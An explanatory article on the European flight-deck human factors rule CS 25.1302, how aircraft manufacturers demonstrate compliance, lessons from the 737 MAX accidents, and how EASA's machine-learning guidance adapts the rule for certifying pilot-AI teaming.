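# The flight-deck human factors rule CS 25.1302 as a template for certifying human-AI teaming

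## What CS 25.1302 requires and why it was written

CS 25.1302 is a European certification rule for the controls, displays and automated systems in the cockpit of a large aeroplane. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in 2007, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a closely matching rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013. Both require a manufacturer to show that trained pilots can use the equipment safely, tell what it will do, and cope with the mistakes they will sometimes make in using it. EASA has since made the rule a starting point for its guidance on artificial intelligence in the cockpit.

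### Requirements and means of compliance

An airliner cannot carry passengers until an aviation authority has approved its design. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, applies for a type certificate for a new aeroplane, or a supplemental type certificate for certain modifications to an existing one. The applicant and the authority agree on the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet, and the applicant then produces evidence for each requirement. In Europe, the requirements for large aeroplanes are in CS-25 (CS stands for certification specification), which EASA amends regularly. According to EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023), an amendment applies to applications received after it enters into force.

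Applicants must meet the requirements in the certification basis. For many requirements, EASA also publishes an acceptable means of compliance (AMC), which describes one way to show that a design meets them. The AMC is not binding, so an applicant may propose another way, which EASA may accept. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains the 2007 texts of CS 25.1302 and its AMC. Their wording reflects this difference, with "must" in the rule and mostly "should" in the AMC. The FAA's equivalent of an AMC is an advisory circular.

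This distinction shaped the rule. A paragraph in an early draft of the AMC narrowed what applicants would have to show. The FAA objected to it as "rulemaking by AC/AMC", because guidance may not remove part of a requirement. The drafters then moved the limit into the rule, as an assumption that the crew acts in good faith, according to the FAA's account in EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 15-2004*.

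### The gap in the earlier rules

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the pilots and the autopilot took conflicting actions. The FAA responded by studying how crews work with cockpit automation on Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker types. It published the results as *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The study team repeatedly heard about automation "surprises", which were not limited to one manufacturer or airline. Pilots reported asking "Why did it do that?" and "What is it doing now?", and wondering what it would do next.

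The team also noted that investigators had cited crew error as a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of all accidents. That figure does not measure how many accidents a better flight deck would have prevented, and the team looked for causes of crew error in design, training and operations. Honeywell, a maker of cockpit equipment, later complained that EASA's draft AMC linked design to accidents without citing any. EASA answered that an AMC does not normally refer to particular accidents, and that the rule was general rather than aimed at particular accident scenarios. The case for the rule therefore rests on a broad pattern in the accident record and includes no estimate of lives saved.

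The record did show that the regulations had gaps. The FAA team found that the American code treated workload as the main question about human performance and paid too little attention to designs that induce errors. EASA lists the gaps in the European code. One paragraph dealt with where controls sit, others with the direction in which they move, and another with how many pilots an aeroplane needs. None covered a menu that a pilot opens with a cursor, or set general criteria for how a display presents information.

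Authorities had also approved designs that they knew contributed to error, because they expected training or procedures to deal with the risk. EASA says in the AMC that this "can often be" the wrong approach. The FAA was more cautious in its proposal in the Federal Register (2011), writing that such an approach "may be inappropriate". Neither agency wanted to rely on design alone. EASA notes that a pilot misunderstanding an air traffic controller does not mean every aeroplane must have a datalink to send the clearance as text. Design, training and operating procedures each address part of the risk, and CS 25.1302 covers the part that belongs to design.

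### The four clauses

The opening sentence covers equipment that pilots use from their normal seats to operate the aeroplane, which excludes, for example, circuit breakers meant for maintenance staff. The equipment has to pass "individually and in combination with other such equipment", so a display that works well alone still fails if it contradicts the one beside it. Compliance depends on the tasks associated with the equipment's intended function, meaning what the equipment is for. Stating that a display will "enhance situation awareness" is too vague, because many different displays do that. EASA needs to know which assessments, decisions and actions the pilots will base on this one.

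Clause (a) requires the flight deck to contain the controls and information that pilots need for these tasks. To hold a safe speed, for example, pilots set "bugs", small markers for minimum and critical speeds, so they need a way to set the markers and an airspeed indication to compare with them. A review of CS-25 had shown that it lacked a specific requirement of this kind, obvious as the need may seem. The aircraft manufacturer Cessna read the American version as an order to describe every function of every device in the flight manual. The FAA corrected this reading in the preamble to its final rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), explaining that a major function of the rule is to make the installed systems, rather than the manual, supply what the crew needs.

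Clause (b) requires controls and information to be presented to the pilots clearly and unambiguously, at a precision that suits the task. Too much precision is also a fault, because it makes a readout harder to read and suggests that the pilot should work more exactly than the task demands. Access must match the "urgency, frequency, and duration" of the tasks, so a function pilots need in a hurry should not be several menus deep. The equipment must also make the crew aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. For instance, a pilot who has dialled in the wrong altitude needs to be able to notice from the displays that the aeroplane is heading for it.

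The aircraft maker Raytheon wanted the word "feedback" for this last duty. EASA kept "awareness" because "feedback" does not cover whether the crew notices the information or can use it. An indication on the panel that nobody notices would still count as feedback.

Clause (c), which covers the equipment's behaviour rather than its interface, is the part that answers the pilots' questions from the 1996 study. It requires "operationally-relevant behaviour" to be predictable and unambiguous, and to allow the crew to intervene. The term means the combined effect of a system's logic, controls and displays as the crew perceives it, to the extent that they need it to plan and act. EASA distinguishes this from the system's internal functional logic, much of which pilots do not know and do not need to know. Predictable means that a qualified crew can know "what the system is doing and why", and can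 keep enough in mind about how it will respond, in foreseeable circumstances, to their actions or to a change in the situation.

An autopilot's response when a pilot selects a new mode can depend on the mode already active, so the same button press can have two different results. The Federal Register notice requires a design that leaves no doubt about which result will follow. Pilots can know which result to expect without reading the autopilot's software if the active mode is plain to see and the rules for changing it are simple enough to remember.

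Raytheon asked EASA to delete the predictability requirement, arguing that it might be impossible to meet because equipment often responds to weather and traffic outside the aeroplane, and nobody can predict which component will fail at a given moment. EASA kept the clause because it was the only one that dealt with the interaction between crew and automation, but rewrote the guidance to address the concern. The AMC's reference to foreseeable circumstances largely answers Raytheon's objection. The crew must be able to anticipate how the equipment will respond to events, but does not have to predict the events themselves.

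The second half of clause (c), on intervention, means that pilots need information about the system as well as a way to turn it off. If air traffic control assigns a new altitude, for example, the pilots have to know which guidance modes are active, which means of complying are available, how to select them, and how to tell that the aeroplane is responding as expected. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to go further and promote designs that keep pilots actively involved in controlling the aircraft, since people who only monitor detect failures later. The FAA declined to mandate this for all systems because of the workload it could impose, but agreed that the design should let the crew understand the situation, detect failures and recognise in time when they need to intervene.

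Even good pilots using good equipment make errors, so clause (d) requires the equipment to enable them to manage the errors that an applicant can reasonably expect in service, for example by letting them detect and undo a wrong selection. These include errors that crews have already made with comparable equipment and those that specialists can predict from general knowledge of human performance. Some are deliberate, as in the FAA's example of a crew that hears a valid alert, takes it for a nuisance alert and skips the procedure. Cessna replied that the FAA should concentrate on reducing nuisance alerts. The FAA answered that another rule already requires that, but kept the example because a design that often sounds false alarms may have led the crew to ignore a valid one.

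### What the rule leaves out

All four clauses are written for a qualified crew trained on the equipment. Designers do not have to compensate for poor training or, as the FAA told Cessna, for habits a pilot brings from another aircraft type. An applicant who seeks approval before a training programme exists should document the novel, complex or highly integrated features that could affect training time or procedures.

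Further limits apply to clause (d) alone. It excludes errors of skill in flying by hand, meaning control of flight path and attitude with the primary controls, which other requirements address. It covers only crews acting in good faith, so it also excludes sabotage, obvious disregard for safety and acts under threat of violence. The British aviation authority thought this too obvious to state, but EASA kept the wording to limit the duty. Honeywell wanted the clause to cover unforeseen errors as well, but EASA refused because applicants would then have to handle every error by design.

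EASA reads the words "to the extent practicable" as protecting the crew's authority to act as well as the manufacturer's budget. For example, guards and interlocks on an engine shutdown control prevent accidental shutdowns, but too many of them would keep a crew from shutting down a burning engine in time.

The certification basis also limits the rule's reach. Older aircraft types do not have to meet the rule unless they undergo a significant change, such as a comprehensive flight deck upgrade. Bombardier, another manufacturer, complained to EASA that this seemed to reward companies for keeping old systems with poor human factors. Garmin, which makes avionics, told the FAA that very few wholly new designs had gone through certification since 2006 and that "very few applicants have truly complied with the EASA rule". Garmin is an interested party, but its comment is a reason not to assume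 that much experience with the rule had accumulated by 2013.

### From Europe to the United States and to other aircraft

The FAA assigned the subject to a joint working group of authorities, manufacturers and pilots under a task dated 22 July 1999 (FAA, *Flight Crew Error*, 1999). The group reported in June 2004. EASA published its proposal that November, received 82 comments, and adopted the rule with Amendment 3 to CS-25 in 2007. FAA documents give the year as 2006, but EASA's decision is numbered 2007/010/R, and in May 2007 EASA was still inviting reactions to its replies to the comments.

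The American final rule appeared on 3 May 2013 and took effect on 2 July. Its heading gives the amendment number as 25-138, which FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew; Correction* (2014) corrected to 25-137. The American wording in force in August 2026, given in eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, differs from the 2007 European text in a few places.

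| Point | CS 25.1302 (Amendment 3) | 14 CFR 25.1302 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the crew can safely perform | "their tasks" | "all of the tasks" |
| Information under clause (a) | What "these tasks" need | What "the defined tasks" need |
| Duty under clause (d) | Equipment must "enable" error management | Equipment must "incorporate means to enable" it |
| Conduct outside clause (d) | Anything not in good faith | Malice, recklessness, violence, threats and duress |

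Read strictly, clause (d) of the American rule requires the applicant to identify a feature, while the European clause requires only a result. The FAA still regards the two rules as harmonised, and explained its list of exceptions as a more detailed statement of what good faith means.

Canada and Brazil have counterparts, numbered 525.1302 and 25.1302, according to *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) by the manufacturers' association GAMA. EASA (2021) published CS 27.1302 and CS 29.1302 for rotorcraft in June of that year. The small-rotorcraft version, printed in EASA's *CS 27.1301 Function and installation*, also covers crew members who work in the cabin, such as the operator of a rescue hoist, and it omits "to the extent practicable" from clause (d). For vertical take-off aircraft such as air taxis, the related requirement is VTOL.2600, on the flight crew interface, in EASA's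 special condition for that class. EASA later drew on the rotorcraft guidance and on lessons from recent projects when it revised its material on flight-crew equipment for large aeroplanes in Amendment 28, according to its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023).

Cessna had warned in its comments that such subjective criteria would lead authorities, and even offices within one authority, to different conclusions. The FAA expected harmonised rules and guidance to reduce the problem, since the disagreement came from having no criteria at all. Five years later a group of certification authorities opened a work item on 25.1302, and CATA (2018) describes divergence among them despite identical requirements and guidance.

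## How a manufacturer shows that a flight deck meets the rule

The AMC to CS 25.1302 sets out a procedure for showing compliance, in which the applicant first describes what each piece of equipment is for and finally delivers evidence that crews can use it safely. The FAA's 2013 circular follows the same steps with a few differences. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25*, a notice of proposed changes, covered the flight-crew material in 2022, and EASA amended that material in 2023, so newer projects may use a later version.

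Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a flight management system (FMS) in which pilots enter route changes on a touch screen instead of a keypad. The FMS is the computer that stores an airliner's route and can guide the aeroplane along it. When air traffic control gives the airliner a new route, a pilot enters the change and the FMS shows it as a temporary plan. The aeroplane keeps to the old route until the pilot confirms the new one.

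### From intended function to certification plan

The applicant first states the intended function and the crew's tasks for each item of equipment, its controls and indications, and its individual features. EASA expects about as much detail as in a pilot's handbook. It also supplies questions for checking the statement, such as what other information pilots will combine with the equipment's, and what abilities the designer assumes they have beyond those the licensing rules require. For the touch screen, "manages the flight plan" would be too vague. The applicant could instead write that pilots prepare a route change on it, compare the change with the controller's clearance, and then accept or cancel it.

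Next, the applicant rates each feature for integration, complexity and novelty, which together set the level of scrutiny. Integration is the extent to which systems depend on one another in ways that affect how the crew operates the aeroplane. Complexity is how complicated the feature is for the pilots, for instance in the number of items on a display or modes on one knob. A feature is novel if it brings in new technology, needs unusual procedures, changes how pilots interact with a system, or puts an existing system to a new use that changes their tasks. The AMC contains no scale for these ratings, so the applicant and the authority have to agree on which features need extra attention. A novel but simple feature will probably need less scrutiny than a novel and complex one.

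In the example, integration is high because the FMS feeds the map display and the autopilot. Pilots already know the temporary plan from the older version, but entering it by touch is new to them, so touch entry should get most of the extra scrutiny.

A feature with a low rating still needs evidence. The FAA objected that an early draft of the AMC seemed to require evidence only for "selected" features, and EASA rewrote the passage. For a familiar feature, the applicant can often cite a design that the authority has already approved as evidence.

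The applicant then lists the requirements that apply to each feature, including CS 25.1302 and the older rules on controls and crew workload. This list becomes a matrix that pairs each requirement with a proposed means of compliance. For the touch screen, separate entries might cover reach from either seat, legibility in sunlight, and detection of a wrongly entered waypoint (a named position on a route).

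The authority has to agree to the proposed means of compliance. EASA advises applicants to involve the authority early, before they invest in a feature it may refuse. A certification plan lists the new features, the tasks and procedures they affect, the requirements, and the agreed means of compliance. The authority gives "certification credit" for an assessment that it accepts as part of the formal demonstration.

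### What automated systems must make plain

The rule's clause on system behaviour matters most for automated systems that pilots supervise, such as the FMS and the autopilot. In the AMC, EASA turns the questions that pilots asked in the FAA's 1996 study into criteria for displays. The crew should be able to see what the system is doing, what it is trying to do, and what it will do next. The displays should also show what the pilots have entered and when the system changes state.

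A temporary plan makes these questions harder because it puts two routes on the screen at once. If the routes looked alike, a pilot could mistake the one awaiting confirmation for the one the autopilot is flying. EASA therefore wants flight decks designed so that pilots cannot confuse preparing a new task with the task in progress, and so that the preparation does not disturb that task.

Under the guidance, a design should have few modes, and the action that engages a mode should not depend on which mode is already active. The crew needs a clear indication when the system changes mode by itself. The system should also inform them when it is nearing the limit of its authority or cannot perform at the level they selected.

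The applicant has to explain how it identified the functions and conditions in which pilots may need to intervene, and how it knows that each means of intervening suits the task. If the applicant relies on analysis, EASA wants either agreed criteria for the depth and breadth of the analysis or an inherently complete method. The FAA asks only for a thorough description. Pilots also need to be able to return to manual control when conditions require it. In the example, they must be able to cancel the temporary plan, and to leave the FMS route if a controller orders an immediate turn.

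EASA also asks applicants to show that they have divided functions sensibly between the crew and the system. The FAA questioned this idea in its comments on the draft, arguing that automating a function, besides moving it from the crew to a machine, changes the crew's tasks and may add new ones. EASA refined the text but kept the subject, and the FAA's own circular also has a section on it.

This part of the guidance excludes systems that need little or no crew interaction, which EASA calls automatic systems. EASA's examples are digital engine controls, yaw dampers (which suppress unwanted side-to-side swinging of the nose) and fly-by-wire systems, and it leaves them to other parts of CS-25. The FAA omits fly-by-wire from its examples, but its exclusion is stronger because it places automatic systems outside clause (c) itself. Both agencies draw the boundary by how much interaction the design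 calls for, but the crew may have to interact with such a system far more when it goes wrong.

### Ways of managing errors

For the clause on crew error, a design should meet at least one of three criteria. EASA puts them, "in a general sense", in order of preference:

1. The crew can detect the error, recover from it, or both.
2. The effects of the error are evident to the crew, and the aeroplane can still fly and land safely.
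3. The design discourages the error, for example with a switch guard or a confirmation step, or it prevents the effects through system logic or redundancy.

EASA does not explicitly say why prevention is not its first choice, but too many protections can hamper a crew, as guards on an engine shutdown control can, and crews may find ways round any that become a nuisance. EASA does recommend discouraging errors that pilots cannot reverse. For instance, many aeroplanes have guards over the switches that disconnect the generator drives, because the crew cannot reconnect a drive in flight. The FAA's circular lists the same methods but does not rank them.

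The AMC describes the temporary flight plan both as a means of detecting errors and as a confirmation step. Suppose the pilot selects the wrong one of two waypoints with similar names. The FMS can reject a name that does not exist, but this one is valid, and the FMS cannot determine which waypoint the controller meant. The pilots therefore have to compare the displayed route with the clearance to detect the error. If they notice it, they cancel the change. If they confirm the change, the map and the aeroplane's turn give them another chance to notice, and in mountainous terrain a ground-proximity warning may give them a last one.

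Both agencies accept an alert as a way to detect an error only if the alert relates directly to that error. The FAA gives the example of a pilot who accidentally shuts down a hydraulic pump. The resulting alert may look the same as one for a failed pump, so the crew may discover the mistake only while working through the procedure for lost hydraulics.

The applicant also needs to know which errors to look for. The FAA complained that EASA's draft explained how to judge whether an error was manageable but not how to identify errors. The adopted AMC directs applicants to errors already known from service and to sessions with pilots, which may reveal errors nobody had listed.

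### Producing the evidence

EASA says in the AMC that there are six general means of compliance but lists only five. A cross-reference to a missing paragraph suggests that the sixth was a separate entry for demonstrations. The FAA lists the same five.

| Means | What the applicant provides | Example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with an approved system | A window design identical to an existing one | Features approved on different aeroplanes may clash on one flight deck |
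| Design description | Drawings, a description of the layout, or the design philosophy | A new alert that follows an accepted alerting philosophy | Drawings cover only geometry and graphics; a philosophy is rarely enough alone |
| Calculation or analysis | A paper assessment in which nobody handles the equipment | Whether pilots can see the instruments from their seats | The authority may question the method or the relevance of borrowed data |
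| Evaluation | Results from a mock-up, bench, simulator or aeroplane that need not match the final design | Whether pilots from 1.58 m to 1.91 m tall can reach the controls | Results are only as good as the likeness to the real flight deck and tasks |
| Test | Results from equipment that matches the final design, with the authority present | Reflections on the displays in a darkened cockpit | In flight, some conditions are hard to find or unsafe to create |

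When Raytheon objected to the words "must be shown" in the rule, EASA answered that testing is not the only acceptable way to show compliance. Applicants usually combine several methods. For the touch screen, an applicant could use a statement of similarity for the logic of the temporary plan, which has not changed, and an analysis to predict how turbulence affects touch entry. But EASA considers analysis insufficient for a new type of control, so pilots also have to try the screen.

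The American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities at first applied the rule differently, but later agreed on how to run such sessions. In *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew*, from the Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft, they generally reject a strategy that relies on one test at the end of a programme. Applicants should assess the design repeatedly and reassess it after changes. Each set of assessments needs at least three to five different crews, trained to resemble pilots qualified on the type. The crews fly realistic scenarios without knowing in advance which failures or events will occur.

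A trained observer records the pilots' errors, hesitation, late responses and unexpected strategies, and what they say. The pilots then explain what they intended in a neutral debriefing. Questionnaires alone are inadequate because crews do not notice all their own errors. Workload ratings alone cannot establish compliance either.

To test the route change, the manufacturer might have a controller name one of the two similar waypoints while a minor failure occupies the crew. The observer would note who checks the temporary plan, who hesitates and who confirms it without looking, and would then ask each crew which waypoint they thought they had selected. If several crews confirmed the plan without looking, the manufacturer could make the changed part of the route stand out more and repeat the session. Once the design is settled, a simulator test would check the complete task, and a flight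 test could confirm that touch entry works in the real aeroplane. The reports go to the authority as evidence for the matching entries in the matrix.

The authorities have differed over how much early sessions should count. In Europe, applicants do most of the demonstration during development, while the FAA prefers to keep the right to evaluate the final version. The agreed guidance permits partial credit for unfinished equipment if the applicant can show that the differences from the final design do not affect the results.

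The choice of pilots remains a weak point. The authorities want pilots with a wide range of training and experience, but GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* notes that current guidance lacks detailed selection criteria. A manufacturer's own test pilots, who may have helped develop the screen, will probably find it easier to use than an airline crew would.

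### Why there is no permitted error rate

Applicants also carry out a system safety assessment of how likely technical failures are and how serious their effects would be. EASA wants the work on crew error to complement this assessment but remain separate from it, because no validated method can reliably predict how likely crew errors are or all the sequences of events in which they may occur. Applicants may still propose a quantitative approach, but they have to show that it is valid.

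EASA considers it unfeasible to set criteria for error frequency in simulator sessions, because error counts are ambiguous. A session without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too easy. Errors may result from a fault in the design, the procedures or the training, or from an unrealistically hard scenario.

Tests with a small number of crews can reveal kinds of error and the reasons for them, but they cannot show that an error is rare. Suppose that one crew in a hundred would confirm the wrong waypoint. If five crews each fly the scenario once, the chance of seeing the error at all is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. If none of them makes the error, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true error rate as high as 45 per cent.

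The FAA proposed that information should support the crew's tasks "without contributing to crew confusion". EASA rejected the phrase for a similar reason: applicants would have to prove a negative. The drawback of this caution is that a finding of compliance rests on judgement and includes no figure for how often crews will make mistakes.

### Assumed crew responses and the 737 MAX

The rule assumes that pilots are trained. Safety assessments also assume that they will respond in particular ways, for instance by recognising a failure and acting in time. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents called such assumptions into question. A Lion Air aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft on 10 March 2019, both shortly after take-off, killing 346 people in total. The investigations focused on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push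 the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser without a command from the pilots.

The American rule, § 25.1302, did not automatically apply to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing applied for certification on 30 June 2012, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The Federal Register published § 25.1302 ten months later. A changed aeroplane normally has to meet the requirements in force on the date of application, and may qualify for exceptions even from those. Boeing also chose to meet some later amendments, and the dates alone do not show whether § 25.1302 was one of them. Without evidence that it was, the accidents cannot count as a failure of the rule. CS 25.1302 was already in force in Europe, but it applies to a modified older type only if the change is significant.

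Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, said the two crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* quotes him describing a gap between those assumptions and the experience of pilots who faced multiple alarms at once. He added that the board's recommendations did not analyse the crews' actions, which were a matter for the accident investigations.

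The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures needed updating. Its chair asked whether certification adequately considers how several alarms and being startled affect pilots who may never have met the failure, even in training. Boeing and the FAA had not applied, or had only partly applied, some of the methods then available for dealing with human factors and system integration. The process for certifying changed aircraft had worked for discrete changes but had not adequately addressed their combined effects.

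Crew response was only part of the problem. The safety issues listed by the FAA (2022) include MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the trim. Boeing designed the software for high-speed turns and later adapted it to low speeds, where it became much more aggressive.

It is uncertain whether § 25.1302 would have exposed these problems. Its requirement that equipment work in combination would have given the authority grounds to examine how crews coped with several alarms at once. Putting an existing function to a new use also calls for re-examining the crew's tasks. But MCAS worked without pilot input, so an applicant might have classed it as an automatic system and left it out of the work on system behaviour.

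These assumptions belonged to the hazard assessment, which the AMC keeps separate from its work on crew error. A 2022 EASA memorandum addresses how to validate them with human factors methods. When EASA proposed the memorandum, FlightGlobal described it as a structured method for checking expected crew behaviour, including how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023) mentions the memorandum, so its statement that no guidance on such validation existed is too sweeping.

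GAMA recommends that manufacturers validate assumed crew responses with representative pilots, both for single systems and for the whole flight deck, as the guidance on 25.1302 prescribes. They would do more validation when the task is more critical or the design is more novel, complex or integrated. They would also include unchanged parts of the aeroplane, because a new function can affect how pilots respond to an old one.

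## How EASA's AI guidance builds on the rule

EASA publishes its early expectations for AI in aviation as concept papers, ahead of any formal rule. The first, *First Usable Guidance for Level 1 Machine Learning Applications* (2021), covered Level 1 systems, which assist people. Issue 2, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), added Level 2 systems, which take decisions or actions under human oversight. In Issue 2, EASA calls CS 25.1302 and its AMC a "valid initial framework" for Level 1 and a possible basis for further human factors requirements at Level 2.

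A concept paper does not bind applicants by itself. EASA can apply its contents to a project through a special condition, which covers features that existing specifications do not address. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that the agency was already using the first two papers this way, although the second was still a draft. Issue 2 applies only to models that stop learning before approval. For now, EASA also does not accept machine learning in items at the two highest assurance levels, which belong to the most safety-critical functions.

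### What each AI level takes from the rule

The AI levels describe how a system and its user share decisions and authority. The table shows the levels in Issue 2, with EASA's examples.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example | Human factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Display that detects nearby traffic | Existing material, such as CS 25.1302 and its AMC |
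| 1B, assistance | Supports a choice between options | Full | Assistant that proposes a diversion | Adds operational explainability |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the user's direction, with a preset division of tasks | Full | Assistant that configures the aeroplane for approach | Adapts existing requirements and adds criteria for teaming |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and can change the division of tasks | Partial | Virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flights | As for 2A, with far more on communication and shared goals |
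| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person can override it after an alert | Limited | Drones that one person on the ground manages | Needs more than the Level 2 guidance |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | Not applicable | Fully autonomous flight | None for a user, since there is none |

Suppose an airliner's destination airport closes during the flight. A Level 1A system could predict the weather at alternative airports, and a Level 1B system could recommend one of them. A Level 2A system could set up and fly the diversion the pilot chose. A Level 2B system could also take over the radio at the pilot's request and give reasons for choosing a different airport.

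A system has one fixed level, based on the most it can do. An assistant that usually gives advice but sometimes acts on its own is therefore Level 2, and in case of doubt the applicant should assume the higher level. EASA is not entirely consistent about the boundary between Levels 1 and 2. In one passage of Issue 2, the user carries out every action at Level 1, but a note elsewhere allows some Level 1 systems to act automatically. The boundary matters because a higher level gives the applicant more objectives to meet.

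EASA expects a Level 1A system to change pilots' work little, so its guidance adds nothing to CS 25.1302 at that level. At Level 1B, pilots start to base decisions on the system's recommendations and need some idea of where those came from. EASA therefore adds operational explainability, which means giving the user understandable, relevant and timely information on how the system reached its result. From Level 2A, the system also acts, so EASA adds objectives for dividing work between the system and the pilot.

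In Issue 2, EASA gives two different accounts of when AI will affect the certification rules. In the human factors chapter, it writes that existing certification requirements "will have to be adapted" at Level 2A. In an annex, it expects no effect on the certification framework until Level 2B, where a partial transfer of authority may require changes to the certification specifications. The two passages are consistent if EASA means to keep the text of CS 25.1302 unchanged at Level 2A and change only the guidance on complying with it.

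### Tracing the clauses

Issue 2 consists largely of numbered objectives. Those labelled EXP concern explainability, those labelled HF concern human factors, and those labelled CO describe the system and its use. None of the EXP or HF objectives cites a clause of CS 25.1302, although EASA quotes clause (d) at the start of its section on error management. The other links in the table below are inferences from similar wording or purpose.

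| CS 25.1302 | Related objectives | What they add | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and intended function | CO-01, CO-02 | Each user's role, goals and degree of teaming with the system | Inferred from purpose |
| (a) Necessary controls and information | EXP-10, EXP-12 | Which outputs need an explanation, and what it should contain | Inferred from purpose |
| (b) Clear and unambiguous form | EXP-11 | The same test for explanations | Inferred from matching wording |
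| (b) Suitable precision | EXP-13, EXP-14 | The amount of detail, which the user may be able to adjust | Inferred from purpose |
| (b) Access suited to the task | EXP-15, EXP-16 | When an explanation appears, and more detail on request | Inferred from purpose |
| (b) Awareness of the effects of crew actions | HF-10, HF-20 | Acknowledgement of spoken requests and gestures | Inferred from purpose |
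| (c) Predictable behaviour | EXP-12, EXP-17 to EXP-19 | Reasons, their validity, and the system's operating limits | Inferred from purpose |
| (c) Ability to intervene | HF-04 | A chance to check or veto certain decisions | Inferred from purpose |
| (d) Error management | HF-26 to HF-30 | New kinds of error, including failures of teamwork | Stated by EASA for the section as a whole |

EXP-11 is the closest match. It requires explanations in "a clear and unambiguous form", the test that clause (b) sets for controls and information.

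EXP-12 goes further than the rule by requiring an explanation that lets the pilot judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. Pilots can usually work out why a conventional system acted if they know its active mode and a few simple rules, but a machine-learning model may have no such rules. EASA suggests that the explanation could include the system's goal, the conditions it was trained for, the factors it considered, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of its data. For example, an assistant that recommends a diversion might explain that it ranked a longer runway above a shorter flight, and name the weather report it used.

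Some of these suggestions, such as the weight of each factor, come close to the internal logic that, under the AMC, pilots do not need to know. EXP-13 can call for less detail, because the amount should depend on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system. A long explanation takes attention that a busy pilot may not have, but a very short one may not help the pilot understand the decision. EASA leaves the applicant to find the balance.

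The timing of explanations raises a similar problem. If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants it to tell the crew first, because the gear changes how the aeroplane performs. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. Knowledge from training also helps pilots interpret what the system does. EASA calls this "latent explainability", and it resembles the rule's reliance on a trained crew.

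Objective EXP-17, which requires a valid explanation, has no real precedent in CS 25.1302. An ordinary mode display shows the system's state directly, but an explanation of a model's output can sound plausible and still misdescribe how the model produced it. EASA suggests no means of compliance for this objective.

EXP-18 and EXP-19 deal with a model's limits. Other objectives in Issue 2 require the system to monitor whether it is still within its operational design domain (the conditions its makers designed and tested it for) and whether its confidence in its output is high enough. EXP-18 adds procedures and training for when the system is outside that domain or its confidence is too low. EXP-19 requires the user to be told of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. This extends the AMC's advice that a system should inform the crew when it nears the limit of its authority, although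 the wording is closer to CS 25.1309, the rule on system safety.

EASA introduces the error objectives with clause (d), but not all of them correspond to it. HF-26 calls for a design that makes user errors less likely, which EASA says is the purpose of clauses (a) to (c). HF-28 to HF-30 are closer to (d). They call for a system that tolerates errors, gives the user a chance to detect them, and informs the user when it has detected one. For example, the system might read an entry back before acting on it, or alert a pilot who has not made an expected radio frequency change.

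### Teaming and speech

EASA wrote objectives HF-01 to HF-09 mainly for Level 2B, and most of them have no counterpart in CS 25.1302. These objectives concern what information the system should have and what it should do as a member of a team.

HF-01 to HF-03 require the system to build a representation of the situation, use it to support the pilot's awareness, and help keep the two in agreement. The representation includes the state of the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot. The system should be able to change the representation if the pilot corrects it. The flight-deck rule requires equipment to give pilots information, but does not require it to keep track of what they understand.

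HF-04 carries over the practice of having a second person check certain decisions. The system must be able to ask the pilot for this check early enough, and with enough information, for the pilot to intervene. This is the only objective in the group with a clear precedent in the rule, since clause (c) already requires that the crew be able to intervene.

HF-05, HF-06 and HF-08 introduce negotiation. EASA notes that a pilot under a heavy workload can fixate on one plan. The system should then recognise a poorer strategy and propose a better one, with reasons, but it must accept a refusal. When something goes wrong, it should share its diagnosis, the root cause, a solution and the likely consequences. In the diversion example, the pilot might reject the recommended airport because of a sick passenger, and the system would have to take that argument into account.

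HF-07 requires the system to detect poor decisions the user makes when time is short, and to alert and assist the user. EASA suggests that the system could recognise time pressure from the phase of flight, how fast the pilot operates the controls, or stress in the pilot's voice. Unlike clause (d), HF-07 covers the pilot's judgement about the flight, so the equipment and the pilot have to assess each other. EASA accepts that a decision can only be judged against the information available at the time, which makes "poor" hard to define in advance.

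HF-09 allows the division of tasks between the pilot and the system to change during the flight. At Level 2A, the designer fixes which tasks belong to the system in each phase. At Level 2B, the pilot could tell the system to handle the radio for the rest of the flight or to run a single check. The full set of tasks the system can be given stays fixed, and the pilot and the system may not hold the same task at once. Under CS 25.1302, by contrast, the applicant describes the crew's tasks before approval.

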